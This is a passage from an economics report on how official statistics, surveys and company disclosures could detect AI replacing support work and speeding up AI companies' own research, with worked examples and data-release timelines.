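Employment grew at the firms that spent the most on AI in Ramp's records, but tended to fall at the firms in the Census Bureau's survey that had built AI most deeply into their operations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish workers and found that large language models had small effects on the labor market (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market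 Effects*, 2025).

One reason for the disagreement is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Suppose two pump makers each have 100 employees. The first has a full order book, buys AI tools and grows to 106 employees, though without AI it would have needed 110. The second has no new orders, doesn't buy AI and stays at 100. Someone comparing the two firms would conclude that AI created six jobs, when it reduced hiring by four. The comparison could also make AI look worse for jobs than it is, if struggling firms adopt it to save money.

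Competition between the firms can also distort the comparison. If the first pump maker uses its savings to cut prices and takes customers from the second, the second may stop hiring. The comparison would then link AI adoption to more jobs, even if the two companies together employed fewer people. A firm that has stopped hiring because it plans to buy AI next year would also count as a non-adopter.

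Many firms expect the main effect on employment to come later. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Companies occasionally reveal how many people they would have hired. Gizmodo reports that the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC said the firm had dropped plans to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and gave AI as a reason. Outsiders could not have found these cancelled hires in payroll data. But PwC may have had other reasons for the change, and it may prefer to cite AI because it sells advice on it.

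### Recording AI as a reason for job cuts

Governments could ask employers whether AI caused their layoffs. American law already requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days ahead. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers in its notices whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs.

Employers' answers about why they cut jobs may not be reliable. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, but that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. The same company might not mention AI on an official form, since admitting that it has replaced people with software could bring bad publicity.

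The Globe and Mail cites a study that attributed fewer than 5 percent of American layoffs in one year to AI adoption. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over, because the payroll data suggest that firms have adjusted mainly by hiring less. In the example of the 1,000 companies, AI eliminated 500 paralegal jobs without any layoffs, so even a complete record of layoffs would not include them.

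In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill to make large companies regularly report both layoffs caused by AI and posts they had decided not to fill because of it. If the pump maker were large enough, it could report the paralegal's old post under such a rule. Reporting the second paralegal it might have hired as the business grew would be much harder, because that post never existed and perhaps nobody at the company ever discussed it.

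## Do productivity figures show a hidden effect or a small one?

Firms that use AI instead of hiring should still raise measured productivity, because they make the same sales with fewer hours of work. According to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), American output per hour has risen by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. But the recent rate is close to the average since 1947, 2.1 percent, and the pickup began before many firms used AI.

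Economists disagree about why productivity figures don't show a larger effect from AI. The effect may still be small, it may take years to arrive, or statisticians may be measuring it badly.

### Small, delayed or mismeasured

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the effect is small. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes his conclusion that, given the tasks AI models are meant to perform, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Acemoglu wrote this in 2024 about much weaker models, so his conclusion is more useful for explaining the figures so far than for forecasting future ones.

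Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, expects much larger gains after a delay. Similarly, Chad Syverson (2026), another of those economists, calls AI plausibly the newest general purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and notes that earlier ones led to faster productivity growth. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, also stresses that transformations take time, but in *The AI Moment?* (2026) she treats AI's eventual effect on productivity as uncertain.

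SemiAnalysis makes the boldest claim that statistics miss AI's output. Coyle and Poquiz, like Korinek and McKelvey, argue that the mismeasurement takes more limited forms.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Effect is small | Effect is delayed | Effect is mismeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | AI users need about as many as other firms | Firms save few until they have reorganised | Firms already need fewer for the same sales |
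| Profits | AI makes little difference | Lower at first, then higher | Already higher, unless customers get the savings |
| Sales | Outside suppliers lose little business | New products arrive years after adoption | Suppliers lose business, and price indexes miss better products |
| Industries | Heavy users of AI look like the rest | Early adopters pull ahead first | Statistics credit the wrong industries |

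Of the three explanations, mismeasurement is the hardest to reconcile with modest aggregate figures. A large saving in labour would show up in those figures even if statisticians left out internal work, unless they also mismeasured something else, such as the price of what firms sell to households.

Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, hours worked in American businesses outside farming rose by only 0.7 percent while their output rose by 6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In-house AI substitution would produce this pattern, but so would any other source of productivity growth.

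### The timing of the pickup

Carollo and colleagues argue that AI's effect on productivity is both small so far and delayed. In a Federal Reserve staff paper reviewing evidence up to about June 2026, they conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". They attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually, because adoption is growing, AI models are improving quickly, and AI tools already seem to be speeding up research.

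Official productivity growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.1 percent in 2025, while AI use rose over the two years. About 6 percent of firms used AI in late 2024 and 10 percent a year later, according to the Census Bureau survey question's old wording. AI could still have helped, since growth in 2025 might have been lower without it, but it can't be the main reason for the strong growth in 2024 unless a few firms gained an enormous amount.

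In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. The latest estimate for 2025 is above the 2007 to 2019 average but well short of double it, which weakens this more optimistic reading.

The San Francisco Fed has divided the growth in productivity among its sources. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022. Investment and more intensive use of labour and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. They therefore explain about 0.6 points of the 1-point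 acceleration. That leaves about 0.4 points for everything else, including any work that AI has taken over inside firms. (Some of the investment was in data centres, which is an effect of the AI boom but doesn't show that the firms using AI save labour.)

In-house AI substitution should appear mainly in total factor productivity, whose contribution to labour productivity growth has fallen. Wichita Liberty's blog post *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* puts that contribution at 1.5 percentage points in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025. The drop is consistent with a small AI effect, but also with the early part of a J-curve.

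The most recent quarter was much stronger. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7 percent and hours up 0.1 percent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the bureau raised its estimate to 4.9 percent on 8 December. If the bureau left earlier quarters unchanged, growth over the whole year would be about 2.4 percent instead of 2.1. One strong quarter isn't much evidence of an AI boom, though, because productivity also grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then slowed to 1.6 and 0.8 percent in the next two quarters.

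### Do industries that use AI more grow faster?

Industry figures could reveal an effect that is too small to see in the total. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found that industries with higher AI adoption tended to have faster productivity growth. However, a few industries produced most of the national pickup in productivity growth, and AI adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution. Çakır Melek and Miller take this as a sign that AI is still spreading, which fits the delay explanation.

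Highfill and Samuels studied productivity in 61 private industries with the same method they later applied to prices. They identified heavy users of AI by their use in 2022, and this group included information, professional services and education. In their main estimate, heavy AI use was associated with total factor productivity growth about 2.1 percentage points a year higher and labour productivity growth about 1.3 points higher.

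The averages behind these estimates make them look less like evidence of an AI boom. The table gives annual growth in percent, except in the last row, which shows how many percentage points purchased services added to output growth.

| | Heavy users, 1998–2021 | Heavy users, 2022–23 | Other industries, 1998–2021 | Other industries, 2022–23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 |
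| Labour productivity | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Contribution of purchased services | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 1.98 |

Labour productivity in the industries that use AI heavily grew at almost the same rate as before. Nearly all of their 1.3-point advantage comes from a slowdown in the other industries. Crediting AI with this advantage requires assuming that software companies and consultancies would otherwise have slowed down as much as airlines and restaurants did. Highfill and Samuels make this assumption explicitly, but it seems doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when industries were recovering from the pandemic in very different ways.

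The result for purchased services is similar. Heavy AI users' purchases of services added more to their output growth than before 2022. The contribution was about 1.1 points a year lower than the model predicted only because purchases in other industries rose even faster, so the gap does not necessarily mean that heavy AI users had brought outside work in-house.

The results also depend on which industries count as heavy AI users. When Highfill and Samuels chose heavy users by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, those industries' advantage fell to 0.9 points in total factor productivity and about 0.6 in labour productivity, and neither was statistically significant. They call their results preliminary. Newer data may not settle the question soon, since the industry accounts BEA (2026) published in April end in 2024.

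*Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, and a larger share of its businesses use AI than in other sectors.

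But output per worker in this sector had already been growing by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so only about 6 percentage points of the increase are above that average. The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers. If it produces about 5 percent of GDP, the extra 6 points would add roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

Even that may not come from AI replacing staff, because the sector sells AI as well as using it. A data centre that rents out more computers to an AI company increases its output per worker, even if its employees work exactly as before. To separate these effects, statisticians would need to compare publishers, for instance, with data centres, and find out whether publishers produced more with the same staff or employed fewer people.

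### What executives report

Executives tend to see larger benefits from AI than their companies' accounts show. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms, who said AI had made their firms more productive and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. Fortune (2026) describes a similar gap in Federal Reserve research that used indicators such as company revenue, and reports that the researchers attributed it to "delayed output realizations".

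Delay is one possible reason, but a firm can also become more efficient without earning more revenue per employee. Suppose ten accountants used to need ten days to close the books each month, and with AI they need eight. Their manager can truthfully report that they are more productive, but if the company keeps all ten and sells no more than before, its revenue per employee doesn't change. That figure will rise only if the accountants spend the two days they save on work that raises sales, or if the company eventually employs fewer of them.

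Executives may also overestimate the benefits of a tool they chose to buy, and companies have reason to sound efficient to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effects aren't clear in aggregate data.

The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were much less enthusiastic, and most reported no effect on productivity. The two surveys covered different countries and probably asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A modest average gain could also come from a few firms that gained a lot.

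Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and demand, and less from cutting costs. If AI mostly helps firms create new products or win customers, the benefits should appear in sales, which statisticians record. In-house AI substitution mainly cuts costs, so this finding weakens the case for a large hidden effect.

Some economists compare the present with the mid-1990s, when businesses had bought many computers but productivity had not yet picked up. The San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in Fortune think an AI boom may have begun that "will only become clear in retrospect". The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), an article from The Economist, notes that much of the 1990s revival came from retailers, which used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock. It reports little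 sign that firms have reorganised around AI in the same way. The lack of reorganisation is a good reason to expect a delay, but the comparison can't show that a boom is coming, because the same lack of results would also fit a technology that turns out to be less useful.

### Why faster tasks may not produce more output

Experiments often find that AI makes individual tasks much faster. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, economist Alex Imas lists reasons why these gains may not show up in the wider economy. One is that researchers often tell participants to use AI and train them to apply it to the task, while ordinary employees may not know how to use it well. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) adds that firms adopt AI unevenly and that the results depend heavily on the other investments they make alongside it.

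A large gain on one task can also shrink at each step between the employee's work and the company's sales. Suppose AI cuts the time a paralegal takes to draft an agreement by two thirds, from 60 minutes to 20.

1. The paralegal spends another 20 minutes checking the draft for mistakes, so the real saving is 20 minutes, or one third.
2. If drafting documents of this kind takes up 10 percent of all hours in the company, AI frees 3.3 percent of them.
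3. If employees use half of the freed time to work at a more relaxed pace, 1.7 percent is left.
4. If they spend the rest on longer internal reports, the company's output doesn't rise at all.

Delays elsewhere in the process can also limit the effect. The pump maker may finish a contract a day earlier and then wait two weeks for the customer's lawyers to reply. It won't sell more pumps until the customer also works faster.

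Imas mentions another reason, Baumol's cost disease. When one kind of work becomes much cheaper, it tends to make up a smaller share of spending, while work that is hard to speed up takes a larger share. If AI made drafting almost free but nursing took as long as ever, further improvements in drafting would matter less and less to the economy.

### Should GDP count work that adds nothing to sales?

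Suppose the pump maker starts using AI to check every purchase order, which nobody did before, and its sales, costs and prices stay the same. If the checks never find a problem, they should not add to GDP, since customers get the same pumps as before. If statisticians counted every document an AI model wrote as output, measured GDP would rise even when nobody read the documents.

Some internal work benefits one firm at another's expense. If the pump maker uses the model to find that a supplier has overcharged it, the pump maker gains what the supplier loses. The supplier may then use its own AI model to dispute the claim. Both companies could end up doing many times more contract work than before and agreeing on much the same terms, so it would be wrong to count all this work as extra national income.

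In other cases GDP does leave out a real benefit. The extra checks might make the pumps more reliable in a way that price indexes miss. Employees might also have an easier day, like the Korean workers who often spent the time AI saved them on leisure at work. That makes them better off, but GDP isn't meant to measure how pleasant work is. Their recorded hours don't change, so productivity figures overstate the work that went into the product.

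Extra work is difficult to value, as SemiAnalysis's example of a literature review that falls in price from $2,000 to $2 shows. Suppose a company used to buy one review a year and now runs 100. Each extra review was probably worth less than $2,000 to the company, since it chose not to buy more at that price, and presumably at least $2. Counting the 99 extra reviews as $198,000 of missing output would therefore probably overstate their value. If they were worth much more than $2 each, they should eventually help the company sell more, charge more or spend less. If none of this happens over several years, the extra reviews probably had little economic value.

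### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

A rough calculation can show how much labour AI might have saved without anyone noticing it in the productivity figures. The share of working hours that AI saves is:

hours saved = share of hours in support work × fraction of that work AI has taken over × time saved on it

Nobody measures the share of hours that firms spend on support work, so we assume it is a quarter. We also assume that AI saves half the time on the work it takes over, after allowing for checking, and that firms keep output the same and cut the hours they no longer need. If *h* is the fraction of hours saved, output per hour rises by *h* ÷ (1 − *h*).

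| Support work AI has taken over | Working hours saved | Rise in output per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Quarterly productivity growth varies by far more than the smaller of these effects. Since the start of 2024, it has ranged from −0.9 to 5.2 percent at an annual rate, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Growth over four quarters is steadier but has still ranged from 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

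Revisions add to the uncertainty. In March, BLS (2026) estimated productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, but by August the estimate was 1.6 percent. The bureau has since raised its estimates for each of the first three quarters of 2026, by 0.5, 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points. In March it also lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters. Largely as a result, its estimate of average productivity growth since the end of 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, that adds roughly 1 percent to the estimated level of productivity.

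Britain's figures also depend on data on hours worked. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, using the statistics office's new method. The old household survey recorded more hours and so showed slower productivity growth.

It therefore seems possible for AI to save about 1 percent of American working hours within a year without a detectable change in the headline figures. Under the assumptions above, AI would then have taken over about 8 percent of support work. That share would be about 13 percent if support work makes up only 15 percent of hours, and about 6 percent if it makes up 35 percent.

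A much larger effect would be hard to miss. If AI had taken over 20 percent of support work in the past year, it would have raised productivity by 2.6 percent. Productivity actually grew by only about 2.4 percent, so all other factors combined would have had to lower it slightly.

A larger total could build up over several years. Productivity rose by 5.4 percent between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 3.4 percent had it grown at the 2007–2019 rate. If AI caused the entire difference, it would have taken over about 15 percent of support work. That estimate is probably too high, because growth was already faster than the 2007–2019 rate before many firms used AI. The true share could exceed 15 percent only if other sources of growth had weakened, many of the people AI replaced had moved into less productive jobs, or price statistics had missed part of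 the gain.

Surveys suggest an effect towards the lower end. In late 2024, workers reported that AI saved them 1.4 percent of their working hours. Even if firms had turned all of that time into output, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the two years after ChatGPT's release, well within its normal variation. The Census Bureau's survey also suggests that few firms had replaced any employee tasks with AI by early 2026.

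## How soon would official data reveal rapid automation, and what would reveal it sooner?

If AI began replacing support staff much faster than it has so far, and those workers didn't quickly find other jobs, US statistics would probably show something unusual within about six months. Identifying AI as the cause could take two years or more, because the earliest figures are the least detailed.

### When the figures come out

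The table gives the usual delays, though a government shutdown can lengthen them.

| Series | First figures | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (monthly survey of employers) | Early the next month | In each of the next two months, then once a year to match payroll tax records |
| Job openings, hires and departures | About five weeks after the month ends | A month later, then once a year |
| GDP | About a month after the quarter ends | In the next two months, once a year, and more thoroughly about every five years |
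| Output per hour | About five weeks after the quarter ends | A month later, then when estimates of output or hours change |
| Payroll tax records | About five months after the quarter ends | In later releases |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | About nine months after the quarter ends | In later releases |
| Survey of occupations | March or April of the next year | Rarely |
| Industry productivity accounts | About 16 months after the year ends | Once a year |
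| Benchmark supply and use tables | About six years after the year they describe | A new set every five years |

The payroll tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance cover nearly all employees. The Census Bureau uses them to compile the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count hires and departures by industry, place and type of worker, but not by occupation.

Early job figures can change a lot. The large revision to job gains in 2025 came only after the year was over.

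The benchmark tables are by far the slowest. They depend on the Economic Census, which covers years ending in 2 and 7, and BEA published the tables for 2017 in 2023. If many firms replaced their lawyers with AI in 2027, the tables for that year might appear in about 2033.

### If AI replaced a tenth of support work in a year

Suppose AI steadily takes over a tenth of the support work in American firms during 2027. As in the earlier calculation, support work makes up a quarter of all hours, and AI halves the time needed for the work it takes over. By December, firms need 1.25 percent fewer hours. Private employers have about 135 million people on their payrolls, so this saves the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million jobs, or 140,000 a month. Firms cut these jobs by not replacing people who leave, and they sell as much as they would have without AI.

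AI companies would notice first, because their customers would be sending them much more work. Payment records such as Ramp's would show the extra spending within weeks, but not whether AI had replaced any workers.

The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey is nearly as fast, but its headline figure might hardly move, because it counts light and heavy users alike.

The first official sign would probably be the monthly jobs figures. If nobody displaced by AI found other work, monthly job growth would be 140,000 lower than otherwise. The margin of error for one month's change is more than 100,000, so the January figure would prove little. The April figure, published in early May, would bring the total shortfall to about 560,000, not much more than the 403,000 jobs that the revision removed from 2025. By August, the shortfall would be close to a million and hard to dismiss as an error.

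Most people would suspect a recession. GDP would help rule that out, because firms usually sell less in a recession. By the end of July, economists would have two quarters of GDP figures and could see that output was still growing while employment fell. That would point to rising productivity, but not necessarily to AI. Firms might instead be shedding staff they had hired by mistake, or lower immigration might have left them short of workers.

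The productivity figures would be less conclusive. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 2 percent, it would grow by about 3.3 percent, which only matches the highest four-quarter rate since the start of 2024.

Total hiring would also be a poor warning sign, even though firms would be cutting jobs by hiring less. American employers hire roughly five million people a month, so 140,000 fewer hires would be a drop of less than 3 percent, and changes of that size are common. The drop would be much clearer among, say, young paralegals, but the monthly survey of hires doesn't record age or occupation. Payroll companies' records include both, and researchers can get them within a month or two.

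Official data would take much longer to reveal the change if the people AI displaced soon found other jobs. Total employment would be unchanged, and industry figures wouldn't help much, because support staff work in every industry. If the pump maker's paralegal became a machinist at another factory, manufacturing would still have the same number of employees. The survey of occupations should eventually show fewer paralegals, but its 2027 results wouldn't appear until spring 2028, and they would include only part of the change because they combine answers collected over three years.

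Data that could link the change to AI would come even later. At the current pace, the industry productivity accounts for 2027 would appear in April 2029, and the Census Bureau's figures on companies' AI spending that year would follow in late 2029. Economists would still have to work out whether the industries that spent most on AI had cut staff because of it.

### When AI developers use their own models for research

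AI companies' own research is the extreme case of in-house AI work. According to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A model used only for in-house research generates no sales for statisticians to record.

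Statisticians record the research as investment, but they value it at cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, mostly on computing. It then builds a model that doubles the speed of its research but doesn't sell the model. If it still spends $10 billion, statisticians record the same investment as before. If the model also lets it save $500 million on researchers' pay, recorded investment falls to $9.5 billion, even though the company is discovering twice as much.

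Statisticians can't easily separate AI research from other research either. Highfill and colleagues explain that BEA estimates research investment from the National Science Foundation's spending surveys. In 2019 one of these surveys included a question about AI research for the first time, and 2,590 companies reported spending money on it. The foundation hasn't asked about AI consistently since.

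Public figures would therefore show a developer buying more chips, building data centres and using more electricity, but not how fast its research was advancing. The clearest public sign might be a much better product, but a company that used its best models only internally might not release one for a long time.

#### What developers have disclosed

Some evidence on the pace of research comes from the AI companies themselves. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because the record would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

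METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed data on 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. No official statistic would have shown this change.

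But the data don't show whether AI caused the rapid fall in loss. In an online comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then released the results of two years of ordinary human research all at once. In that case, the loss would have fallen quickly even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. Publicly known facts about the company fit this explanation well, although gw doesn't claim to be certain.

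Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan added that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

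METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

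Access to private data led METR to a different view from Anthropic's on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic briefly warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. A company's accounts show how much it spends on research but not how fast the research progresses,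 so without this warning, investors would have had little reason to suspect that research had sped up.

Anthropic's acceleration also has a rival explanation, reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. AI coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. METR had seen far more evidence than nostalgebraist, but much of it remains secret, so readers have no good way to judge how strongly it favours AI as the cause.

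The number of lines of code that developers write is easier to count but less informative. Anthropic reports that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa analyzes this report and argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. BEA uses programmers' pay to estimate the value of software that firms make for themselves, so an eightfold increase in code would not by itself change its estimate. The estimate shouldn't rise eightfold anyway, because much of the extra code may be of little use.

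#### A forecast that changed within three months

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, took METR's findings as a sign that AI research was accelerating much faster than it had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

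They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts depend heavily on one assessment of one company, and on METR's rough guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up may not continue.

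If the forecasts are right, official data would arrive far too late. Most of the statistics that could show which industries automated in 2027 would not appear until 2029. People who follow AI research full-time missed the acceleration until METR got inside access, so a finance ministry relying on GDP probably would not have noticed it either.

Even a measure designed for the AI industry could miss rapid automation. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of "AI GDP" improves on counting sales because it includes the computing that developers use for research, whether or not they ever sell the resulting model. But it assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed rate. If research became twice as fast, the computing needed to train a model of a given quality might fall by eight ninths a year instead of two thirds, and the estimate wouldn't change until somebody updated the assumption.

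Their assumption that computing is split equally between research and serving customers has the same weakness. If a company moved half the computing it uses to serve customers to its own research, its electricity use would stay the same, and so would their estimate of the split.

### What finance ministries and central banks could miss

Korinek and McKelvey think late detection would matter most for taxes and interest rates. A finance ministry that bases its ten-year projections on conventional statistics may underestimate the chance that AI will erode wages, and may have no plan to replace the lost tax revenue. They mention sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing the gains from AI, which a government would need time to design.

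A ministry would still learn something from the taxes it collects. The US Treasury publishes daily figures on the income and payroll taxes that employers withhold. In the scenario for 2027, if the displaced staff earned average wages and found no other work, these receipts would be about 1.25 percent lower by the end of the year than they would otherwise have been. Bonuses and changes in tax law could easily hide a drop of that size, but a much larger one would be obvious within weeks. Forecasting would be harder, because tax receipts don't show how much more work AI could take over next year.

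Figures on AI capacity wouldn't solve that problem by themselves. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing power available for AI in the US roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, yet few firms had replaced any employee tasks with AI by early 2026. A ministry that had used capacity to estimate lost wages would have raised a false alarm.

Their argument is stronger for taxes on AI itself. They point out that nobody can say how much such a tax would raise, because official statistics don't measure what would be taxed. The choice of tax also matters when AI is used in-house. A tax on computing would raise money from a model that a developer keeps for its own research, but a tax on sales of AI services would not.

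Central banks set interest rates partly by estimating how much the economy could produce without causing inflation, and they base those estimates on national accounts. Korinek and McKelvey expect investment in AI to raise the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps the economy steady, because AI competes with other industries for electricity, capital and skilled workers. Conventional statistics would show this increase only weakly and late.

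Suppose a central bank sees employment falling in mid-2027. If it cuts interest rates to fight a recession when AI is the cause, it may encourage more borrowing in an economy where investment is already booming. But it would have GDP figures within a month of each quarter's end, and if output wasn't falling too, it would have a reason to hesitate. It could probably avoid the worst mistake without knowing that AI was responsible, though knowing would help it judge whether the job losses would continue.

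### Would organisational change leave more time?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended ones.

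This applies to much support work. The pump maker can quickly check whether an invoice matches a delivery, but may need years to find out whether a contract was well drafted. A company may also need to change who approves contracts and who is liable for mistakes before it can let a model work without a lawyer.

Slower change would give statisticians more time but make the effect harder to see in any one year. If AI took over a tenth of support work in five years instead of one, it would replace about 28,000 jobs a month and add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Neither would stand out from the usual variation. Economists would have to compare firms or occupations over several years, so statisticians would need to start collecting the right data early in the change.

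New surveys and accounts that take five years to build would be useful if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, but if the AI Futures Project is right, only data that already exist, or that AI companies could release within weeks, would be available in time.

### What better measurement would add

Economists have proposed many improvements. The table compares the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would show | Delay | Status in late 2026 |
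|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite account for AI | Size of the AI industry | Years to build | Research papers only |
| Question on AI expenses | What firms spend on AI | Nearly two years | Planned for the 2025 survey round |
| AI questions in the monthly survey of hires | Hires and layoffs that firms attribute to AI | About five weeks | Senators have asked for it |
| Occupations in payroll tax records | Hires and departures in each occupation | About nine months | Washington State collects occupations |
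| Task and time-use surveys | Hours people spend on each task | Depends on the survey | Mostly academic surveys |
| Usage data from AI companies | Tasks that people give to AI | Possibly weeks | Voluntary publication |

Costs are hard to compare because Goldschlag doesn't estimate them for the eleven proposals, all of which build on existing surveys and records. Some proposals would need more money, and others would need changes to data-sharing rules.

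#### Satellite accounts

To build a satellite account for AI, BEA would need to define AI production, identify the relevant products, and estimate how much of each product category is AI. Trade statistics don't show that share directly, because they combine AI chips with other chips. A private data company sells figures on AI revenue, but Highfill and colleagues warn that BEA may not be able to afford them. BEA could instead use the financial accounts of large chip companies.

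Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of computing capacity and spending could also go into such an account. The estimates start from electricity use, so they include the computing behind free chatbots. Statisticians would still need better information on how developers divide their computing between research and customers. The National Science Foundation could collect this through a regular question in its survey and publish only totals to keep each company's figures private.

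In their policy brief, Korinek and McKelvey urge statistical agencies to start now, noting that research took decades to go from a proposed change in the accounts to an official part of investment. BEA economists have published papers on AI production, productivity and prices since January 2025 (listed in New Space Economy 2026, a trade publication), but the bureau has not published an AI account.

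Even a complete account of AI production would leave out most in-house AI work, as AI GDP does. It would be most useful for tracking AI developers and planning electricity supply, and much less useful for finding out whose work AI has taken over.

#### Purchases and usage data

Coyle and Poquiz recommend starting with administrative records or transactions that show which AI services firms buy. The planned question about AI expenses would provide some of this information, but slowly, and it would not separate contract review from other uses.

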